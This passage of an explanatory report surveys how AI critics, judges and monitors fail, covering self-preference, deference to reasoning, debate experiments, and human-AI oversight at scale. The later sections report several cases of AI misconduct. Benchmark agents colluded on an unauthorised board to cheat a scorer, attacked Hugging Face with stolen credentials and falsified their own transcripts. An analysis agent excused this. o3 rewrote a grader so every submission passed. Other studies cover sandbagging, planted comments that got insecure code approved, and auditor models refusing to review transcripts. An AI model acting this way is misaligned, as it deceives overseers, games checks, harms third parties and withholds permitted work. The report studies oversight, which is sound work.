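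Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found that earlier results also confused self-preference with poor judgment. A model that answered a question wrongly may also be bad at judging answers to it, and would then often choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. They took questions that a judge had got wrong and measured the probability that it preferred its own answer to a better one. Then they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer, measured again, and counted only the difference as self-preference.

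On a set of maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong solutions an average probability of 54% and other models' wrong solutions about 34%, leaving 20 points of self-preference. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. On the news summaries from the Panickssery study, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than other models' inferior summaries. These tests used mostly older open models, and some of the larger ones kept a substantial bias. Asking the judge to reason first reduced the bias in some cases but increased it in several Qwen models.

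*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model repeatedly picked 20 story elements, such as events and characters, from a fixed list of 200. All ten then scored the selections for qualities such as originality, without knowing which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also placed Kimi's among the best.

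After the researchers adjusted for quality and for how strict each judge was, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. That figure excludes two judges who gave almost everything similar scores, and including them raises it to 0.18. The test removed the familiar phrasing that might cause self-preference in written answers, so it can't rule out a bias towards a model's own prose.

The effect of self-preference on labels depends on what the judge compares. If one policy wrote all eight answers in a group and the judge adds the same bonus to each, subtracting the average score removes the bonus. The bonus matters more when a developer chooses between answers from different models or passes any answer that reaches a fixed score.

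### Reviewing work in the same conversation

A coding assistant often writes a change to a program and then reviews it in the same conversation. Khullar and colleagues tested ten models to see whether this affects the review. In one condition, the model rated a piece of work that appeared as its own previous turn. In another, it rated the same work in a new conversation, where it came from the user.

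The models were more lenient towards work that appeared in their own turn, especially when they had actually written it. The researchers measured the chance that a randomly chosen working code change got a higher rating than a broken one. This was 0.99 when the model rated the code in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated its work in the next turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in a single reply.

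In another test, the researchers planted comments in the code that led the models to write insecure changes. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a change in its own conversation as in a new one. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave the leak of a confidential document a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after its own turn. The opposite also happened, but only a fifth to a tenth as often. More reasoning didn't consistently help.

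Developers can easily miss this bias if they test a reviewer on a fixed set of mistakes made by people or other models. The bias will mostly be absent from that test, so the reviewer will look better than it is at reviewing its own work.

### Following the answer's reasoning

A critic may read an answer's reasoning and adopt its mistake. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw this in analysis agents that took on the views of the agents they were reviewing. The reasoning can be coherent even if it starts from an error. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) gives an example in which a model tries to name the woman in Green Day's video for "21 Guns". The model places the song on the wrong album, reasons plausibly from there, and names the wrong person.

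Tu and colleagues had judges assess Qwen3-8B's answers to 500 factual questions, first without the model's reasoning and then with it. Only 23.2% of the answers were right. The paper gives its results as shares of all answers, and the table converts them into shares of the wrong answers and shares of the right answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: without → with reasoning | Right answers rejected: without → with reasoning |
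|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

The weakest of these judges accepted almost anything that came with reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the reasoning to catch many more wrong answers, but it also rejected almost half of the right ones. Its accuracy rose from 76% to 84% because most of the answers were wrong. With the same error rates on an even mix of right and wrong answers, its accuracy would have fallen from 81% to 74%.

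The quality of the reasoning also mattered. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning, reading the reasoning made every judge more likely to accept wrong answers. In another experiment, inserting true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning made nearly all judges more likely to reject the answer. The judges were evidently responding partly to how smoothly the text read.

When a critic that tends to side with the answer it reviews supplies training labels, it rewards the policy for explaining wrong answers convincingly. If it advises a judge instead, it may repeat the answer's own reasoning, which the judge could then mistake for independent support.

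### Missing objections and false ones

In the first section's example of 100 answers, the critic raised 24 correct flags and 14 false ones, and missed six flawed answers. The careful judge was right about nine flags in ten. Suppose a more lenient critic drops half of the correct flags, or an overly strict one raises twice as many false flags.

| Critic | Flags to check | Sound answers penalised | Flawed answers passed |
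|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 38 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| Half the correct flags missing | 26 | 1.4 | 19.2 |
| Twice as many false flags | 52 | 2.8 | 8.4 |

If each flag became a label, the lenient critic would cause 32 errors and the zealous one 34. With the judge, the lenient critic leads to 20.6 errors and the zealous one to 11.2, because the judge can reject a false objection but has no reason to recheck an answer the critic didn't flag. The lenient critic also creates less work, so people could mistake its lack of objections for a sign that the answers are good.

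This favours using a somewhat zealous critic for advice, but critics can find too much fault when a developer asks them to look for it, as the Constitutional AI critic and CriticGPT both did.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how much the instructions affect models' judgments of code. They gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program, and asked whether each program met its description. In some runs, they also asked for an explanation, or for an explanation and a repair of any program that failed.

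| Correct programs rejected (HumanEval tasks) | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |

The models gave the verdict before the explanation, so being asked to explain or repair the program must have changed the verdict. In nearly half of the mistaken rejections, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In another 14%, the model relied on a requirement that wasn't in the description. A few rejections may have been fair, since a short description can be ambiguous.

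The fuller instructions reduced the number of faulty programs that GPT-4o accepted. On the largest set of tasks, asking for an explanation and a repair cut that number from 19 to almost none, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451. A developer who is very worried about faulty code might accept that if someone checks the rejections. Used as training labels, these verdicts would penalize almost nine in ten of the correct programs. Jin and Chen propose running the original program and the critic's repair against tests, which would expose many of the faults the critic invented.

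### What reduces the bias

Hiding the author helps when a judge would otherwise see a label saying who wrote the answer. Chae and colleagues showed judges selections of matched quality, labeled either "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Judges scored selections labeled as their own about 0.4 points higher on average on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges showed the effect.

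In Khullar and colleagues' tests, by contrast, telling a model that it had written the work made little difference by itself. Perhaps authorship labels affect judgments of originality more than judgments of correctness, where the judge has firmer evidence. Removing the author's name isn't enough if the work still appears in the critic's own turn. Moving the work to a new conversation takes almost no effort, and in the coding test it restored the score for separating working code from broken code to 0.99, up from 0.89 or 0.92.

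A developer can also remove the user's opinion or present it neutrally. Kim and Khashabi compared the assertion "The answer should be C" with a neutral request to assess the answer "C", giving no reasoning in either case. Models abandoned 75.7% of their correct answers after the assertion but only 16.4% after the neutral request. They also corrected 92.9% of their wrong answers after the assertion but only 31.7% after the neutral request. The correction rate therefore exceeded the abandonment rate by a similar margin in both cases, 17 points for the assertion and 15 for the neutral request. Neutral wording protects a critic's correct objections, but it also makes the critic less likely to accept a valid correction.

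Using a critic from another model family should reduce self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) lists several earlier studies in which judges favoured models from their own family, including one that adjusted for quality. *Jagged Judges* adds some evidence that models are also more persuasive to judges from their own family. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the verdicts of its sibling, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 62% of the time, and those of other companies' models 47% of the time. The corresponding figures were 72% and 62% for GPT-5.4, and 55% and 36% for Grok 4.1 Reasoning.

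Part of this difference may come from the particular models, because two of the siblings, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave way more than any other judge overall. Leading models from different companies also share many errors, so switching model families won't remove every blind spot.

Finally, a developer can show the judge both sides at once. When Kim and Khashabi presented the original answer and a fully reasoned challenge together, models abandoned 31% of their correct answers, down from 45% when the same challenge came as a reply in a conversation. They also corrected fewer of their wrong answers, 56% instead of 66%. The gap between the two rates still grew from 21 to 25 points, the best result of any format tested. For critiques, this would mean asking for the best case for and against an answer, then giving both to the judge together. The benefit depends on the judge, though, since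 GPT-4o mini abandoned more correct answers when it saw both sides together than when it was challenged in conversation.

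## Does the judge check a critique or defer to it?

A judge who sees both sides can still accept one of them without checking it. In the first section's example of 100 answers, a judge who carefully checked every flag cut the errors from 20 to 9.8. A judge who checked half of the flags and upheld the rest unread would leave about 15 errors. A judge who defers treats the critique as a label rather than as evidence, and a developer who looks only at the verdicts cannot tell whether the judge checked or deferred.

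### Five pairs of models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers the most direct evidence on AI judges. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal explain in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that they tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers. They used 976 programming problems with hidden tests and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 collection. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids and asks for the grid that the same rule would produce from a new one. Both kinds of problem have answers that can be checked, so the researchers could compare every verdict with the truth.

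In one condition, called consultancy, the stronger model wrote an answer and defended it to the judge. In the other, called debate, a second copy of the stronger model also read the answer, decided whether it was right, and argued for that view. The second copy was free to agree with the answer, whereas many earlier debate experiments forced one side to defend a wrong answer.

Most of the answers were right, so a judge who accepted everything would have had a respectable accuracy. The researchers therefore scored judges by macro-F1. For each kind of answer, right or wrong, they calculated

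F1 = 2c / (2c + m + f),

where c is the number of answers of that kind that the judge identified, m is the number it missed, and f is the number it wrongly counted as that kind. Macro-F1 is the average of the two results. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. A judge who accepts all 100 has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of only 0.43, because its F1 for wrong answers is zero. A judge who rejects 15 of the 25 wrong answers and five of the right ones has an accuracy of 85% and a macro-F1 of 0.78.

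| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
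| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant. The last two changes could easily be due to chance, though the experiment was too small to rule out gains of three to five points. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, accepted wrong answers fell from 18.3% to 8.3% of all answers, and the judge no longer rejected any right ones.

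More text alone doesn't explain the gains. In a preliminary test on code, the researchers gave the judge two independent answers instead of one, each with its own defence. The stronger Qwen pair's score didn't change significantly, and the weaker pair's fell by 5.6 points.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the later speeches, the judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict on 94–99% of the answers. Removing them cut the Gemini pair's estimated cost per puzzle from $0.49 to $0.13. Replies may matter more during training, where Kenton and colleagues found that they helped a weak judge.

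### Checking or copying?

The researchers had a Claude Opus model read samples of the judges' transcripts and record whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the program on an input or deriving the puzzle's rule. The last column of the table gives the results. When gpt-oss-20B had only the critic's first message, it checked even less often, in 16% of its correct verdicts. Nobody has compared these ratings with a human reader's, but the fall from 82% to 31% is too large to be explained by rater error.

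Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treats the critic's statement as a claim to verify instead of just summarising it. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at writing them, so this alone wasn't enough for debate to help.

Both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in the other two, so the study cannot show which condition mattered more. The three successful pairs were also the most capable. In principle, a judge that checks critiques could gain from a critic no better than itself if the two miss different flaws, but none of the five pairs tested this.

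The paper's error rates suggest another problem. The critic's own verdict, agree or disagree, could have been used as the label without a judge, and the table compares the critic's errors with the judge's.

| Judge | Judge's errors, answer only | Judge's errors, debate | Critic's own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 22% | 12% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 8% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 19% | 22% |
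| gpt-oss-20B | 17% | 17% | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25% | 22% | 24% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge was about as accurate as the critic, so a judge who copied the critic every time would have done about as well. The transcripts suggest that these judges did check the critiques, but checking added little accuracy beyond the critic's verdict. A developer who wanted labels for these tasks could have used the critic's verdicts without running a judge.

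The judge's checking matters more if the critic becomes less reliable. The researchers didn't train any of the models, so their critics were not rewarded for misleading the judge. If a judge copied a critic like the trained ones in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic's made-up claims would end up in the labels.

The weaker judges in the last two rows weren't just copying the critic either. If gpt-oss-20B had done so, its error rate would have risen to 20%. When it accepted a wrong answer, it had usually only restated what another model claimed. A judge that doesn't check may side with the answer as easily as with the critique.

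The benefit also depended on the judge and its instructions. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that had written the answers and critiques, the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. It shrank because the larger judge did much better than the smaller one without a critic, but no better when both had one.

Simpler instructions halved the gain for the original judge, to 7.3 points, because it did better in consultancy and about the same in debate. Under the longer version, the judge had to distrust the answer's defence and do its own trace of the program before deciding. The simpler instructions made gpt-oss-20B's verdicts worse, partly because more of them were in a broken format.

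Telling a judge to check the models' claims can evidently backfire. In one debate, both models correctly approved a program. The judge produced a test, as instructed, but then rejected the program, saying that an index of −1 would overwrite the last item in a list. The line above the one it cited prevents this.

### A tree and a zero

The researchers illustrate their account with two programming problems. In the first, a program receives two numbers, n and s, and must build a tree with n points. Each point has a subtree, made up of the point and everything below it, and the subtree sizes must add up to s. If no such tree exists, the program should print "No".

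The smallest possible total comes from a star, a tree in which every other point is attached directly to the root. The root's subtree has n points and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one, so the total is 2n − 1. The program under review rejected a requested total s as too small, printing "No", only if s was less than n. With n = 3 and s = 3, it therefore built a tree, although the smallest total is 5.

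Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, made a table of check marks, and accepted the program. In the debate, it tried n = 3 and s = 3, traced the program step by step, and found that the resulting tree had a total of 5. It then rejected the program, which had failed six of its ten hidden tests.

Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with pointing out the bound and giving a failing case, but the transcript printed in the paper shows that the critic's official position was that the program was correct. It had listed n = 2 and s = 2 as a test that the program passed, though no such tree exists. In the working before its speech, the critic derived the bound of 2n − 1 and realised that the program might be wrong. But its instructions didn't let it change position, so it argued that the program was "fundamentally correct". The judge marked both the program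 and the critic wrong.

It isn't clear whether the judge saw the critic's working, but it noticed the faulty test and tried a similar input. The case is therefore better evidence that the judge checks than that the critic helps. A judge who deferred to the critic's stated position would have accepted the broken program. In the researchers' similar example from the logic puzzles, the critic suspected that a copied section of the grid was wrong, dropped the objection after more reasoning, and approved an answer with 165 wrong cells. The judge tested the dropped objection against the examples and rejected the answer.

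Both cases also suggest an easy improvement, which is to let a critic report a possible flaw as a doubt even after it has approved the answer.

In the second programming problem, a program printed 4 for the input n = 0, where the correct answer was 1. The critic identified this input and gave the correct answer, but wrongly claimed that the program would print 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, then wrote a table of test cases in which the program printed 1 for n = 0 because of a special rule, though the program had no such rule. The judge dismissed the objection and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

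Here the critic had done nearly everything an advisory critic can do. Its objection concerned a single input to a three-line program, and tracing that input would have exposed both the program's fault and the critic's own slip. The judge's table looked like a check, so a developer skimming the transcript might have thought the verdict was careful.

### People with an assistant

Early evidence on people was encouraging. In a 2022 sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues had participants answer 100 multiple-choice questions in conversation with a 52-billion-parameter model that was often wrong. One set of questions came from specialist exams. The other was about stories of about 5,000 words, which participants couldn't finish reading in the five minutes allowed.

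| Correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone, which suggested that they could tell its good answers from its bad ones. Their notes describe sensible ways of checking the answers. On the exam questions, some asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation in between, to see whether the model contradicted itself. On the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and looked it up.

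The results came from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded one unusually strong participant from each group. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which nobody supervising a more capable system could count on. They were overconfident too: on 84 of the exam questions, their combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims because the model made them sound plausible.

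Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, examined the transcripts. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. They were most accurate when they hadn't consulted the model. The researchers suggest that people may have answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

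That strategy could account for the participants' score of 75.4%. Suppose people either know an answer or guess among the four options. To score 57.2% without the model, they would have to know about 43% of the answers. If they defer to the model on the other 57%, and it is right on 57.2% of those, their total is about 76%. The participants may therefore have added nothing by questioning the model. This rough calculation assumes that the model does as well on the questions people don't know as it does overall, which may be too optimistic.

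On the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, less than the 76.8% participants achieved. Recchia and colleagues also found no link there between a conversation's length and its success. With so few participants, the difference may be chance, but these were also the questions on which people could check quotations themselves.

Deferring to a critique works as long as the person knows some things the model doesn't. When the questions go beyond what the person knows, the person and the model together can do no better than the model alone, and no one is overseeing the model.

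### Twenty minutes of research

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people discussed difficult two-option questions with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people who consulted it were right only 69%. Others also read a short argument for each option (a debate with no replies). They were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

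The main experiment gave people a much better chance to check. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and its reasons, and knew that such answers were usually but not always right. They then researched each question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems. Half of them also received six questions GPT-4 had suggested they look into.

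After about 16 hours of research each, people with the suggestions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without them. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so people with the suggestions would have done as well by accepting its answer every time.

Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Someone who weighs evidence well should, on average, lose confidence in a wrong answer as they gather evidence. Participants' confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, so the evidence had some effect. But many seem to have treated finding no contradiction as support for the answer. One, who had found nothing against a wrong answer, wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct". However, there were only 12 wrong answers, and the material online may have misled people the same way it misled GPT-4.

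Experts thought that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Many would also have taken a long time to research. Suggesting questions was still a reasonable way to show people where to look, but the questions weren't critiques, because none contained a claim that a particular step was wrong. A critic that made such a claim might have helped more, but the study doesn't test this.

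Other research on AI explanations supports this. Bowman and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, in which simple explanations made people trust AI answers too much and lowered the joint performance of the person and the AI. Teams also did worse when people saw the AI's answer and reasons before trying the problem themselves. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but did better than either alone when the people were better.

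That pattern is awkward for advisory critiques, which developers most want when the AI is more capable than the judge. But most of the experiments in the review weren't about critiques, and the combination had no overall advantage or disadvantage in the experiments from 2022 and 2023. Judges could record their own view of an answer before they read the critique, an easy precaution that follows from the study by Bansal and colleagues.

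### People judging debates

A debate might counter this deference, because the judge always hears from someone with a reason to disagree. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Results with human judges have depended heavily on the set-up. In two studies from 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer questions about long stories. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge.

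Elasky and colleagues point out that such gains shrink when the judge can read the text too, so part of the benefit probably comes from debaters finding the relevant passage. The comparison can also favor debate because, in many of these studies, the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy look worse than it would with a model that is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges do better than they did with a frontier model that chose which answer to defend.

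Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the newest and largest of these experiments, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One pair of claims was about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. The true claim was that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false claim was that it only funded early research. Someone who believes that supersonic airliners never flew will tend to choose the false claim. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief of this kind.

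Each human judge chose the claim they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. In the consultancy version, where judges heard from only one model and the claim it argued for was false half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no better than chance.

Debate improved accuracy by correcting some misconceptions, but accuracy started below chance because so many judges began with a false belief. Based on the percentages, this group probably had about 92 people, too few for 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing. A single judge's verdict isn't reliable at that level of accuracy. A weighted vote among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

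Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related claims the judges hadn't seen debated. Accuracy on those claims rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

The results were less reassuring when judges discussed their answers. In panels of similar judges, outnumbered members who were right switched to the wrong answer more often than outnumbered members who were wrong switched to the right one. This happened even when the member who was right had been more confident. More varied panels showed the opposite pattern.

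AI judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance. The tasks were very different from those of Elasky and colleagues, whose results seem to conflict with these. A judge can trace a program or compare grids, but it can check a claim about the history of supersonic flight only against what it already knows. The debaters also had to defend the side they were given, and the AI judges already knew most of the answers.

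### What makes a critique checkable

Helpful critiques replaced a question about the whole answer with a smaller one. It is hard to tell whether a program always works, but working out what it does when n = 3 and s = 3 takes a minute. The paper by Elasky and colleagues recommends rewarding critics for objections like this, such as counterexamples, and for stating which premise would change the verdict. It also suggests that, before deciding, judges name the test that would best separate the two sides.

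An objection can be specific and still be hard to check. Critics in the study wrongly objected to right answers in about 1–2% of the logic debates but in 3–11% of the code debates. The researchers think the rate is higher for code because a false rule for a puzzle soon conflicts with the examples, whereas a false account of what a program does looks plausible to anyone who doesn't run the program. One critic rejected a correct program after tracing it line by line but leaving out a step that updates a counter. Another claimed that a grid had a 7 where it had a 6. A judge can disprove the claim about the grid by looking at it, but has to redo the trace to disprove the objection to the program.

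The objection must also be relevant to the verdict. In trial runs on mathematics, the researchers found that models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense. A critic could correctly show that a step was wrong, but the judge would be mistaken to reject the answer for that reason. The researchers now plan to use rubrics that score the individual steps.

Outside code and mathematics, a critic can still point to something the judge can look up. The judge has to trust a critic who says only that an experiment is confounded, but can check the report if the critic says that the treated patients came from one hospital and the untreated ones from another. The judge still has to decide whether the difference between the hospitals matters, which may require an expert, but they would catch a false claim about where the patients came from.

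A checkable critique helps only if the judge checks it, as the case of n = 0 shows. For code, a developer can remove the risk that the judge doesn't check by having a program run the critic's example. For other work, the developer has to test the judge. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing whether the critic beats the unaided judge on a small set of answers with known labels, then reading some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The developer could test this more directly, as in *EduPanel*, by mixing in some deliberately false critiques and counting how many the judge upholds.

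## What happens when there are too many critiques to check?

A developer can plant false critiques to test whether a judge checks what they read, but even a careful judge can run out of time, because critic models write much faster than people read. Opponents of advisory critiques therefore object that most critiques will go unread and take effect by default, and the developer will end up using them as labels without having decided to.

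Suppose the critic in the first section's example reviews 10,000 answers instead of 100. It raises 3,800 flags, of which 1,400 are false, and misses 600 flawed answers. The judge is still right nine times in ten but has time to check only 380 flags, picked at random.

| What happens to the flags | Sound answers penalised | Flawed answers passed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All become labels | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
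| Judge checks 380, the rest stand | 1,274 | 624 | 1,898 |
| Judge checks 380, the rest lapse | 14 | 2,784 | 2,798 |
| Judge checks all 3,800 | 140 | 840 | 980 |

The rule for unread flags affects the result far more than the judge does. If unread flags are accepted, the judge's work removes only about 100 of the 2,000 errors. If they are discarded, the result is worse than using every flag as a label.

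AI developers already face this problem with their own coding agents. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) summarises an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI. At Anthropic, people review roughly thirty monitoring summaries a week. At OpenAI, a model reviews about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, but the review arrives about 30 minutes later, sometimes after engineers have already accepted the code. The code then stays in place by default, whatever the monitor found.

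The usual reply is that people don't have to read every critique if they choose well. They can read a random sample to measure how often the critic is right, and rank the other findings so that they see the most serious ones first. In the example, the judge would uphold about 230 of the 380 sampled flags, or 61%, which is close to the true share of correct flags (63%). The developer could use that estimate to decide whether to let the unread flags stand or repair the critic before using any of them. If most of the false flags in the sample concerned one kind of question, people could check only the flags on that kind of question.

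### Thirteen hundred transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board, where they looked for ways to cheat the benchmark's scorer. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

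Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, compares the transcripts alone to about 10,000 novels. Three people each reading a novel a day would need about nine years to read that much.

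The investigators therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed other agents. The agents searched for patterns, sorted the messages and picked out passages for people to read. They used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI.

The investigators read many messages and selected parts of transcripts themselves, and spot-checked the agents' conclusions as far as they could. Spot checks were difficult because messages and reasoning often made little sense without a lot of context. The analysis agents also produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and didn't highlight the most important findings. The investigators had to defer substantially to the agents, as opponents of advisory critiques would have predicted.

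Random samples worked better. At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, they took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six, so the original search had missed half of the matches. Even by the later count, most of the attack was missing from the data. OpenAI then provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. A new sample indicated that the enlarged set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

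METR warns that the analysis may contain errors nobody caught. One agent left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that didn't exist. Some of the agents under investigation had learned to falsify their own transcripts to show a different command from the one that ran. A search for such falsification found 96 transcripts but missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. Another search, for agents that had considered alerting a human, returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real. People can quickly discard a few false hits, but they have no similarly quick way to find the cases a search misses.

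The investigators also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the episode, and it was even more lenient. It suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the attacker had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents on the message board. Albergotti likens this to excusing a bank robber because his fellow robbers approved the job.

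The investigators also had no protection against deliberate deception. About 5% of the attacking agents themselves ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model had already cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be out of scope. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected one.

Albergotti concludes that countering AI with AI was tested in the real world and proved inadequate. Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI.

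The quotations that people read themselves and the estimate of how complete the data were seem fairly reliable. The anecdotes that agents chose and summarised are less reliable. Claims that something never happened, such as that no agent tried to alert a human, are less reliable still, because the analysis agents could have missed it.

### Testing auditors on known misbehaviour

The investigators couldn't measure how much their agents missed because nobody had labelled the transcripts. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) lets researchers test AI auditors beforehand. It contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them, confirmed that 1,014 were harmless, and labelled the misbehaviour in the others, such as reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

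Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated METR's tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They compared the auditors at a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning each auditor flagged one in twenty harmless transcripts. The strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to review the transcripts. Different instructions would probably have changed that, but Hall and Thompson kept theirs close to METR's so the results would be comparable.

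In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system for solving programming-contest problems. It found that its code shared a software library with the grader, and it changed the scoring function so that every submission would pass. It also wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would now mark every submission correct.

Real misbehaviour may be harder to detect than the examples in METR's dataset. METR found its reward-hacking examples by looking for suspicious scores and keywords, and partly with automated classification, so the dataset probably contains too few of the cases that such searches miss. It has only 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking. METR found no natural sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, then had another model remove references to those instructions from Claude's reasoning. Many of the resulting sandbagging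 examples are obvious.

Auditors also needed to see the agent's reasoning to detect sandbagging well, but seeing it made little difference for reward hacking, which usually shows in the code. A developer who can't see this reasoning should therefore expect to miss more sandbagging than these figures suggest. METR considers good results on the dataset neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real-world risks.

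### How many alarms are real

Because most transcripts are harmless, even a false-positive rate of 5% can produce many false alarms. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour. An auditor that catches 95% of those 200 transcripts raises 190 true alarms. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 harmless ones, which adds 490 false alarms, so only 28% of its 680 alarms are true.

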